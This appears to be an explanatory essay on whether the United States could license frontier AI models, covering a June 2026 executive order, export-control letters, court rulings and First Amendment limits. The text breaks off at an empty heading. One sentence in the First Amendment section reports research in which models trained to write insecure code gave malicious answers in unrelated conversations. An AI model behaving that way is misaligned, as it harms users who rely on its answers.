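# Can mandatory licensing of frontier AI models be avoided, and how long do promises against it last?

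## What a licence for frontier AI would be, and how the White House came to disclaim one

A licence for frontier AI would be a government permission that a company needed before it could lawfully develop or release a frontier model. The term usually means a general-purpose model at least as capable as the best of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build them. Governments already license airliners, medicines, power stations and banks in a similar way. The United States had no such system for AI when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order created a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities and included a disclaimer that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence.

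Some of the dispute over this promise comes from imprecise wording. In early May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported on a New York Times account of the plans then under discussion, under the headline *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. But some of the officials in the story only wanted the government to see new models first, without the power to block their sale, which is far short of a licence.

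### Six instruments and one test

Governments have at least six ways to control the release of a model. They differ in who has to act first and in what happens if the government says nothing. The table lists them roughly from mildest to strictest.

| Instrument | What the law demands | Who must act first | If the government says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The developer files its name and some facts about the model | Developer | The model goes out |
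| Notification | The developer tells the government a fixed time before release | Developer | The model goes out when the wait ends |
| Outside audit | An independent firm tests the model or checks the developer's safety claims | Developer, then auditor | The model goes out once the audit is done |
| Power to halt | Nothing before release; officials may order the model off the market | Government | The model stays on the market |
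| Licence to release | The developer applies and waits for approval | Developer | The model may not go out |
| Licence to train | The developer applies before training starts | Developer | Nobody may make the model |

A hypothetical company finishes training a model in June and wants to sell access to it from 1 September. The model is very good at finding unpatched flaws in software. The responsible government office is understaffed and doesn't answer letters.

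If the law requires registration, the company fills in a form and starts selling on 1 September. Officials then know that the model exists and who owns it. A notification rule with a thirty-day wait changes little for this company. It writes to the office by 2 August and, if nobody objects during the wait, starts selling on 1 September as planned.

If the law requires an outside audit, the government's silence no longer matters, because the company is waiting for a private testing firm. Whether the requirement amounts to a licence then depends on how the legislature words it. A company that only has to publish an audit report can release its model even if the report is bad. But if the model must pass the audit before release, the auditor has a veto, and the country has a licensing system administered by a private firm.

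If officials only have the power to halt a model, the company can start selling it on 1 September without asking anyone's permission. Suppose that two weeks later a customer uses the model to break into a hospital network. The burden is then on the office to gather evidence, issue an order and perhaps defend it in court, and the model stays on sale in the meantime. The order may also come too late, because a trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has the file has the model. If the company has published the weights, an order can't recover the copies people have already downloaded.

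Under a licence to release, the company could not sell the model on 1 September if the licensing office had not replied. It might still be able to use the model internally, which is one reason some proposals would require a licence to train. The company would then have had to apply before training began, and without a reply it would have had no model in June.

Preclearance, which appears beside "licensing" in the June order, is a form of licence that requires a particular model to be reviewed and approved before release. Another form is granted to the company, which may then release its models as long as it keeps to the conditions.

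A licensing rule is close to a notification rule if the regulator loses its chance to object after a fixed time. The American drug law of 1938, which people tend to remember as the start of approval before sale, worked this way. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for licensing frontier AI, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and raised the limit to 180 days in 1962. Licensing is also not always stricter than notification, since an office that grants each licence within a day burdens companies less than one that halts releases often and without warning.

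### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Calls for a licence came early, partly from the industry. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US government, told a Senate hearing on 19 April 2023, "I think we need a licensing regime", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He had in mind cyber weapons, biological weapons and disinformation. Four weeks later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that he favoured a combination of licensing and testing for the "development and release" of models above a threshold of capabilities (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023), so his proposal covered training as well as sale. He suggested an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence, as quoted in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't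 rush into regulating AI*. Senators of both parties, including the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, backed the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified alongside Altman, disagreed with him. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, rather than the technology itself. Under her approach, our imagined company would need no permission for its model, but a hospital or bank would have to assess the impact before putting the model to a risky use.

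The fullest early treatment is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose many contributors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper sets out increasingly strict options, from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority that can fine a company after the fact, to a licence for wide deployment and then a licence for development. It argues for licensing development on practical grounds. Thieves can steal a model before its release, companies use models internally long before they sell them, and small-scale testing with outsiders is already much like deployment. It also cites two American precedents. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens have to register with the government and accept inspections.

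But they propose a licence only for the highest-risk activities, and only where other approaches look inadequate. They say it might have been too great a burden for the models of 2023, and warn that a government that moves too early may lock in bad rules.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licence in a legislative outline. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reports that Blumenthal called the outline the first tough and comprehensive blueprint for AI protections. Under the archive copy in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), developers of models like GPT-4 would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to run programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could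 audit them. These conditions mostly concern how a company operates. The outline does not make clear whether each new model would need its own approval, or what would happen if the body did not respond to an application. The outline never became law.

President Joe Biden acted first, with a milder measure. His executive order of 30 October 2023, reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of very large models report on their training runs, on who held the weights and how they protected them, and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Until the Secretary set other conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23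 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. A company that had filed its reports could release its model without waiting for a reply, which puts the order near the registration end of the table. But Biden also asked the Department of Homeland Security for recommendations on regulating the training and release of models that might help someone build biological or chemical weapons.

*Certified Safe*, published the following year, shows what a real licence would have added. It proposes a process based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer planning a training run above a threshold of computing power would first need a Training Authorization. To get one, it would submit details of the model, a timetable, a forecast of how the model's abilities will grow, and its security measures. During monitored training, the regulator and developer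 would draw up a list of requirements for that model and plan at least one experiment for each. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check them. If the model met the requirements, the regulator would issue a card stating the conditions for legal deployment. Approval would have to be explicit, so a developer that received no answer could not proceed.

The same report acknowledges several obstacles. Developers might use an unapproved model internally, a threshold of computing power might catch harmless models, and the process might slow American companies down. Nobody had yet written a complete list of requirements that would show a model to be safe, or devised reliable experiments to test each one. The report's urgent recommendations included better tests and a definition of readiness for release, which suggests that a licensing office opened in 2024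 would have had few standards for judging models.

Biden's weaker rule did not last either. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

### From Mythos to the order of 2 June 2026

For the next year the administration presented itself as the industry's deregulator. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto adviser, accused Anthropic of frightening the public to get rules that suited it. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal legislation, which recommended that Congress "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI*.

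A month later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public, saying it could find critical software flaws quickly and in very large numbers. The size of its lead over rival models is open to dispute. According to Tom's Hardware, the British government's AI Security Institute found Mythos the most capable model on cyber tasks but not dramatically better across all its evaluations, and researchers at AISLE, a security company, got open models to detect many of the same flaws. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in government software. The New York Times treated the model as the likely cause of what came next, but cited no source who confirmed this.

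Discussion then turned to reviewing models before release. Lennett (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some officials publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", which, taken literally, means a licence. Others wanted early access to models but no veto over their release. Two former White House advisers, Dean Ball from the Trump administration and Ben Buchanan from Biden's, asked Congress to require outside audits of the companies' safety claims.

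By 21 May a draft had leaked, and ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reported that an announcement was expected as early as that day. Under the draft, the government would get models 90 days before release, though some companies had asked for 14. By contrast, a group of Republican politicians had written to Trump calling for government approval of "potentially dangerous" systems. The White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the signing, then cancelled the event after what Lennett describes as an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had left his post in March. Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China.

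The abandoned May draft appears to have been voluntary. Lennett, who quotes it, found a framework that was voluntary on its face and already contained the disclaimer. The quoted text is better evidence than ITPro's report that developers "could be forced" to hand over their models, or the mention of stricter requirements in Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. An unnamed source also told Axios that some people in the negotiations pushed for a compulsory scheme and that Sacks held them off. This may well be true of the talks even if the leaked draft was voluntary. The same source credits Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, with pushing for the disclaimer. Since the May draft already contained it, they had probably won that point before the signing fell through.

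Trump signed the revised order on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) lists two notable differences from the earlier version: the review period was shortened from up to 90 days to up to 30, and the Secretary of Commerce was added to the officials to be consulted.

The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to set up the review. In that time they must develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross that threshold. A developer may then ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.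 The 30 days come before the release to those partners, although some press coverage described them as a countdown to public sale.

The order's scheme is milder than registration. It doesn't penalise a company that stays out or require approval for one that joins, and if the NSA never answers, the company may release its model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore describes the scheme as stopping short of formal licensing. It also says the scheme could fail if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the danger.

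Critics faulted the order for opposite reasons. According to Lennett, Senator Bernie Sanders thought it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw in it a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and expected officials to use it to gain more control.

### The argument that a licence will come anyway

Thierer's suspicion and the events behind it can be developed into a four-premise argument that the disclaimer will fail and the United States will eventually license frontier models.

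1. *The promise binds nobody for long.* Trump undid Biden's order with a signature on his first day. His own White House opposed a new regulator in March 2026 and by May was discussing a review of unreleased models.
2. *Accidents and new capabilities will create demand for control before release.* Mythos seems to have done this without any accident. Anthropic's description of what the model could do was enough.
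3. *Those in power will want to meet the demand.* A president fears the blame for an attack carried out with AI. Military and intelligence agencies have a further motive, since a model that finds flaws in software is useful to them and they would like to see it first.
4. *No weaker rule will satisfy it.* Under every instrument short of a licence, a slow government finds the model already on the market, and nobody can recall published weights.

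The conclusion needs all four premises. Someone who gives the first an 80 per cent chance, and each later one 80 per cent if those before it hold, should give the conclusion about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). These figures are only an illustration, but they show how four steps can each seem likely while the conclusion remains unlikely. A severe attack could raise the second, third and fourth figures together. If each rose to 95 per cent, the conclusion would have a chance of about 69 per cent.

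The same history can also support the view that the promise can hold, because a promise without legal force can still have strong defenders. In May, when Sacks no longer held his White House post, he, Musk and Zuckerberg needed one night to stop a voluntary order with a 90-day window. A later president who wanted a compulsory order would face the same people, or others with the same interests, and the same worry about China.

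Demand for licensing is also a poor guide to what becomes law. In 2023 the head of OpenAI publicly asked for a licence, senators of both parties welcomed the idea, and two of them wrote it into an outline. Congress passed no such law, and the executive branch imposed only a reporting requirement. In 2026 the "FDA for AI" became a voluntary 30-day look. Each time, politicians adopted something much weaker than the boldest advocates wanted, and no revolt followed.

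A licence also might not work. A licensing office needs tests that distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, and *Certified Safe*, which favours such an office, lists the lack of these tests among the main obstacles. If AISLE is right that open models can already find many of the flaws whose discovery made Mythos famous, licensing only the few most capable models would also improve safety less than it seems to. A government that weighed these difficulties might prefer audits, as Ball and Buchanan do, or rules for dangerous uses, as Montgomery did.

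The fourth premise is the hardest to judge from the record so far. Anderljung and colleagues would turn to licensing only where other approaches look inadequate, and a country mostly learns whether they are by trying them. By June 2026 the federal government had tried only one reporting duty, which was in force for less than fifteen months. No existing model had crossed its threshold when *Certified Safe* went to press.

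## What the disclaimer forbids and what other law allows

The argument that a licence will come anyway rests on the premise that the promise of June 2026 won't bind anyone for long, but that promise legally binds hardly anyone even now. Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 is a single sentence on how to interpret the rest of the section. It doesn't order officials to refrain from anything, and it doesn't change the powers Congress has given agencies. Whether the executive branch could license frontier models therefore depends on the statutes that grant those powers and on how broadly judges would let officials interpret them.

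### The sentence itself

The disclaimer in the Federal Register concerns any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for "new AI models", a term that includes frontier models. It states that nothing in its section "shall be construed to authorize" such a requirement, whether the requirement applies to a model's "development" or to its publication, release or distribution.

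The disclaimer applies only to "this section", meaning section 3, which contains the classified tests and the voluntary review. It does not cover section 2, on the government's own cyber defences, or section 4, on prosecuting hackers. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a client note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, treats the disclaimer as covering the whole order. The error matters little today, because no other section gives anyone power over a model's release. It could matter if a president added one, for example on biological weapons, because the new section would have no disclaimer unless its drafters included one.

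The words "construed to authorize" make the sentence a rule of construction, which settles a doubt about what a text means. Without it, a Treasury official might have claimed that an instruction to design a review implied a power to make companies take part. But the sentence doesn't stop an official from using a licensing power she finds in an act of Congress, because she wouldn't be relying on section 3 and the sentence contains no command such as "no agency may require approval".

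The remaining words narrow the promise further. The word "mandatory" leaves officials free to make taking part attractive or staying out expensive. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, that the government is a large customer for many of these systems. "Licensing, preclearance, or permitting" are all forms of prior permission. The list omits registration, notification, compulsory audits and a power to halt sales, so the section disclaims none of them.

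The order does not define "new". A model already on sale is hard to call new, so the disclaimer probably does not cover an instruction to withdraw it. The word "development" is more helpful to developers. It includes training, so the disclaimer covers a licence to train a model as well as a licence to release one.

Several readers took the sentence to mean more than this. On the day of the signing, David Sacks wrote on X that the order "expressly forbids the creation of a new licensing, preclearance, or permitting regime", as NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported. According to Hayes and colleagues, the order "explicitly bars" the government from turning the review into a compulsory one. That is closer to the text, because officials can't use section 3 to make the review compulsory, though they could still do so under another legal authority. Sacks's claim is easiest to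 defend as a political one. A president who signs such a sentence lets his subordinates know what he wants, and most of them would hesitate to propose the opposite.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) also credits the clause with ruling out an "FDA for AI". It adds that the same section orders a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that a compulsory regime would need such a benchmark. If the agencies do the work section 3 assigns them, a later licensing office will already have some of the tests that *Certified Safe* found missing, at least for cyber risks.

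Section 5 removes most of any legal force the disclaimer might have had. Under section 5(a), nothing in the order may "impair or otherwise affect" the authority that the law grants to a department or agency. This wording is standard and also appears in the 2025 order reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), but it still has legal effect. Any power the Commerce Department had over AI models on 1 June, it still had on 3 June. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party against the United States", so a developer can't sue an agency for breaking section 3(c).

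Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) nonetheless counted the June order among the reasons to doubt that the Commerce Department's export directive of 12 June would survive a lawsuit. Given section 5, a judge could not enforce the order's disclaimer, so the order could help a challenger only indirectly. A judge interpreting an older statute might give weight to the fact that the White House had disclaimed any licence ten days before an agency imposed one.

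The president can also remove the disclaimer without anyone's agreement. He can revoke or amend an executive order by signing another, as Trump did with Biden's. A new order could delete section 3(c) and leave the rest of the June order in force.

### Four kinds of promise

A government that wants to promise not to require a licence can put the promise in an executive order or a statute, and can write it as a rule of construction or an outright ban. These combinations differ a good deal in strength.

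| Promise | Who can undo it | Who can sue on it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive rule of construction, such as section 3(c) | The president alone | Nobody | Any licensing power in other law |
| Executive ban on licensing | The president alone | Nobody, if the order has a clause like section 5(c) | Licences that a statute requires, and any exception the president makes |
| Statutory rule of construction | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | A company that faces a demand based on that statute | Licensing powers in other statutes |
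| Statutory ban on regulation | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | A company that faces a demand within the ban | Agencies and instruments that the wording misses |

The imaginary company described earlier finished its model in June and plans to sell it from 1 September. On 15 August, the Commerce Department sends the company a letter forbidding it to release the model until the department approves it.

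Suppose first that only section 3(c) is in force. If the department's letter relies on section 3 of the order, the department has no case, because the president has said that section 3 gives no such power. If the letter relies on an export-control statute, section 3(c) is irrelevant. The company can still sue, but it has to argue about that statute, as it would without the disclaimer.

If the order had instead read "no agency shall require approval before the release of an AI model", the letter would violate the president's order, and the company's best option would be to call the White House. If an overeager official sent the letter, the president could have it withdrawn that afternoon. If the president wanted it sent, he could sign an exception, and the company would be no better off than before. A judge would not intervene as long as the order contained the usual clause denying enforceable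 rights.

When the disclaimer is a rule of construction in a statute, the result again depends on which law the letter cites. Suppose Congress passes a law on AI testing and adds that nothing in it authorises a licence. A letter that relies on that law would fail in court, and nothing the president signed could change that. The testing law would not block a letter that relies on the export statute.

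The company is safest under a statute that bars every agency from requiring approval, whatever any earlier law allows. It can then challenge the letter in court, where the judge only has to decide whether the letter demands approval. A hobbyist won a roughly similar case when a court struck down a federal registration rule for model aircraft. The government's lawyers would look for gaps in the statute. If it bound only the Commerce Department, another department could write the letter. If it only banned requiring approval before release, officials could wait until 2 September and order the model off the market.

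Section 3(c) is a rule of construction, which is weaker than a ban, especially when agencies have other powers to fall back on. It also offers less protection than a statute would because it is part of an order, and this matters most when the president himself has changed his mind.

### Licensing without Congress

The disclaimer does not affect other laws, so one of them might still support a licence. Officials have used or considered three.

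The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 comes closest to allowing mandatory licensing. It lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decide which goods, software and technology need an export licence. The bureau can also require a single company to get a licence for a certain kind of export by sending it a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers with possible links to weapons of mass destruction.

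The letter Anthropic received on 12 June 2026 went much further. It required a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or elsewhere, could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls it the first enforcement of export controls against access to an AI model and considers the legal basis "plausible". He distinguishes three things the department might be controlling, which the law treats differently.

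The weights are the easiest case, because they are the technology itself. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, so a control on weights would mainly affect a company's own foreign employees, including some of the researchers it needs to fix the faults that worry the government.

The model's answers are a harder case. Export rules define technology as "information necessary" to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether this theory can support the June letter. The department named the models but didn't identify any answers or the controlled items they might lead to, and the answers it was worried about didn't exist yet.

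The government's position is weakest on access to the running model. Handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country only if the technology is "released." In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that potential access is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the underlying technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The deemed export rules also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the human-readable source code from it.

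The government can answer that access may in time give away much of what the weights contain, because a rival laboratory can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the replies, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review replies that if sharing object code isn't a release just because source code can slowly be reconstructed from it, distillation shouldn't make access a release either. The comparison is imperfect, since American laboratories, including Anthropic, now regularly complain about distillation, and a judge could reasonably think it a more practical threat than the reconstruction of source code. But the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export law to foreign remote access, and Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover it.

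The provisions the department cited don't fit well either. One concerns military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter also applied to Canadians and Danes. The other, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, is broader and gives the government a stronger case. The department could also have put models on its public list of controlled items. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

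Even on the government's reading, a company that sold a model only to US citizens and lawful permanent residents would need no export licence. In June this limit did not help Anthropic in practice, because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality and had to switch the models off for everyone. A company with strict identity checks would be in a stronger position. A company that published its weights might be too, because the export rules exempt software that has already spread widely.

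The second statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA, the basis of most American sanctions. Once the president has declared an emergency, it lets him block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury has used it to bar the supply of certain cloud-based services to Russia, which looks closer to cutting off access to a model than anything in the export rules does. But the Berman Amendment, which limits IEEPA, bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. The existing emergency declaration on information technology covers American imports from adversaries. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review considers this route even shakier than the export rules, and it too applies only when a foreigner is involved in the transaction.

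The Defense Production Act has no such restriction, which may be why Biden's lawyers chose it in 2023 as the basis for requiring reports on large training runs. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine what else it could support. The act lets the president put defence orders ahead of private contracts and compel companies to supply information, and it forbids hoarding materials he declares scarce. Under a generous reading, he might be able to tell cloud companies to serve government-vetted customers first, or to refuse unvetted ones. That would come close to requiring a licence to train, because developers can't train models without computing power.

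But Congress wrote the act to secure supplies for defence, and licensing would restrict supply. Advanced chips might count as scarce, but model weights can't, because anyone who has them can copy them. Mark and Scher conclude that the act would not support restrictions on publishing weights or selling access, and that relying on it carries too high a risk of losing in court. No court has ruled on this, because nobody challenged Biden's order before Trump revoked it.

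Mark and Scher report that no agency has the power under existing law to require approval before release, and that Congress must act. Their view deserves some weight because they had reason to hope for the opposite. Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both groups concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and the two call approval before release a sound policy.

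### Two Supreme Court doctrines

Their confidence on this point comes largely from two recent changes in how courts read statutes. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim power over a matter of great economic or political importance. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency could by statute set standards for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction", and it read that phrase to include moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court held that so large a change to the energy market needed clearer authorisation than that phrase gave.

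A licence for frontier models looks like an even clearer case. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and no statute mentions approval of AI models. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that the doctrine would apply to a general licensing scheme. It is less certain to apply to one letter about two models. Government lawyers could present such a letter as the routine use of an old export power, in a field where judges tend to defer to the executive. An administration that wanted to avoid the doctrine would therefore do better to send letters one at a time than to announce a system, although enough letters would start to look like a system.

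The other change came with *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). For forty years, under the *Chevron* case, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. They now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may give the agency's view some weight depending on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time it is. Consistency is a problem for the Commerce Department, which would have to explain why "release" covers a chat with a hosted model in 2026 when it told exporters in 2016 that potential access was not enough.

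Congress could meet both objections by passing a licensing law, but the agency in charge would then need time to write the rule. The White House budget office may take up to 90 days to review an important draft rule, the public normally gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office may take up to 90 more days to review the final version. If both reviews take the full 90 days, these stages last seven or eight months in total, not including the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. The criteria must also have a reasoned basis in evidence, or a court can strike them down as arbitrary. By the time a test for dangerous models became law, developers might have moved on to models that it didn't fit.

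Congress can waive the steps that cause this delay, and rules on military or foreign affairs are exempt from the comment period. So are rules for which an agency shows "good cause". A court accepted that justification for a 2003 rule on revoking pilots' certificates, which responded to the attacks of September 2001. But the usual timetable helps explain why officials in a hurry would prefer a private letter.

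### The rule against prior restraint

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, would limit Congress as well as the agencies. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which is government action that stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. The government lost when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take from that case a test that allows prior restraint only to prevent "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. In 1979 a judge did block a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, and no higher court ruled on it.

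A ban on publishing AI research would have to pass that test, which Mark and Scher think would be difficult without hard evidence of destruction. They think a licensing requirement for models would be more likely to pass.

They start with the weights, trillions of parameters that nobody reads or discusses one by one. The weights are instructions to a machine, so they resemble the object code that an appeals court declined to protect in the *Bernstein* litigation over encryption software. The First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, because engineers write them, read them and argue about them. It probably also protects the text that a person produces with a model, as that person's own speech.

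The argument would apply even if the weights were protected as speech. Courts allow a licensing system to affect speech if the standards for approval are clear, the decision comes promptly, the applicant can go to court, and the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. A system that is as neutral about what anyone says as a rule on public park hours doesn't need these safeguards.

A safety test might not count as content-neutral, because checking for bioweapon instructions means looking at what the text says. The government would then have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts little more speech than it must. Mark and Scher think it could, and rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes, without requiring proof that the groups were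 about to attack the United States. Lower courts have also let the government restrict computer files for making guns.

Critics can attack the argument at several points, some of which the paper raises. A court can tell a skyscraper's lift shafts from its façade because the shafts have a function that the façade doesn't share. But a language model's function is to produce language, so it may not be possible to regulate that function without regulating the model's speech. Safety tests can also change a model's speech by accident. Researchers have trained models to write insecure code and found that they gave malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code. Retraining a model to pass a federal test could likewise alter its answers about politics, even if no one in government asked for this.

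*Holder* is also a narrower precedent than the argument needs. It concerned help to named terrorist groups, whereas a licensing requirement would keep a model from every customer, nearly all of them harmless. The Supreme Court has also never decided whether software or a model's output is speech.

The part about safeguards is the most persuasive, because it could succeed even if a court decided that weights are speech. But it would rule out some kinds of licence. An office that left applications unanswered would violate the requirement of a prompt decision, so a lawful licence might need a deadline like the 60 days in the drug law of 1938. The classified threshold in the June order would be a poor standard for approval, because a developer could not know in advance what it had to satisfy. The burden of proof is a larger problem, because *Certified Safe* and similar designs make the developer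 show that its model is safe, but the government might have to show that the model is dangerous if the First Amendment applies in full.

### Rulings since June 2026

A case about the June letter could have answered some of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports its claim that the letter went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Legion's law firm Spencer Fane, records that the government then lifted the restrictions and Legion dropped the case. The court therefore never decided whether access to a model is an export. The episode also shows how hard it is to get such a decision, because the government can achieve its aim with a letter in weeks and withdraw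 it before a judge has read the briefs.

The closest rulings come from a different dispute, in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk and telling agencies to stop using its products. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it proper notice and acted arbitrarily. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that she did not accept a further claim that the government had violated the separation of powers. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* quotes her acknowledging that the government is "owed deference on weighty issues of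 national security", but she found that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic.

A month later, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different procurement law. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the vote was two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk, and that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

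Both cases concern what the government buys, which it can control far more freely than what companies sell to the public, so neither is direct evidence of whether it could require a licence. They do suggest how a challenge to such a requirement might go. Judge Lin never had to decide whether a model is speech, because evidence of a grudge was enough to decide the case. An agency that kept a careful technical record and stayed off social media would be much harder to beat on that ground. The Washington judges disagreed over how far officials may apply a security statute beyond the threat Congress had in mind, and a court would face the same question about export law. Anthropic has challenged the Washington decision, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (13 November 2026).

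## When a voluntary review works like a licence

No court has decided whether the government may license frontier models, and the question may never come up if companies comply voluntarily. If officials ask a company to delay releasing a model and it agrees, there is no order to challenge. The government can therefore keep its promise not to require licences while companies still wait for officials before releasing a model, as they would under a licence.

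A promise survives formally until it is repealed or amended. It survives effectively as long as what it ruled out isn't happening in practice. If a town keeps its promise not to charge for parking on the books, but its wardens collect a "voluntary contribution" from every driver, the promise has survived only formally. If the town repeals the promise but never charges anyone, it has survived only effectively.

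The June 2026 disclaimer seems to have survived formally. In late November, Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* still described the federal approach as largely voluntary, and bills that would require audits or evaluations before release had not become law. Critics argue that the promise effectively failed within weeks. They call the result de facto licensing, meaning that no law requires approval but in practice developers don't release models without it.

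### Four questions

People could apply that label to any official who rings a company with a worry, so it needs a test:

1. Can the government delay a release?
2. Does it set the standard that a model has to meet?
3. Does refusal carry a penalty?
4. Does it choose who gets access?

For a new medicine in the United States, the answer to the first three questions is yes. The manufacturer can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it, the FDA decides what evidence is good enough, and selling without approval is illegal. The answer to the fourth is partly yes, since many drugs need a prescription.

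The answers on delay and penalties matter most in judging whether a voluntary review works like a licence. Developers don't need permission from a government that can't delay a release, and its requests are only advice if refusing them carries no penalty. The answers on standards and access mainly show how much discretion officials have, and so how easily they could abuse it.

A late or limited release is weak evidence of a government hold, because developers also hold models back for their own reasons. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April, before there was any review to join. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short on safety. A delay counts as a government hold only if there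 is some evidence that the company wanted to go ahead and that officials stopped it.

### June to August 2026

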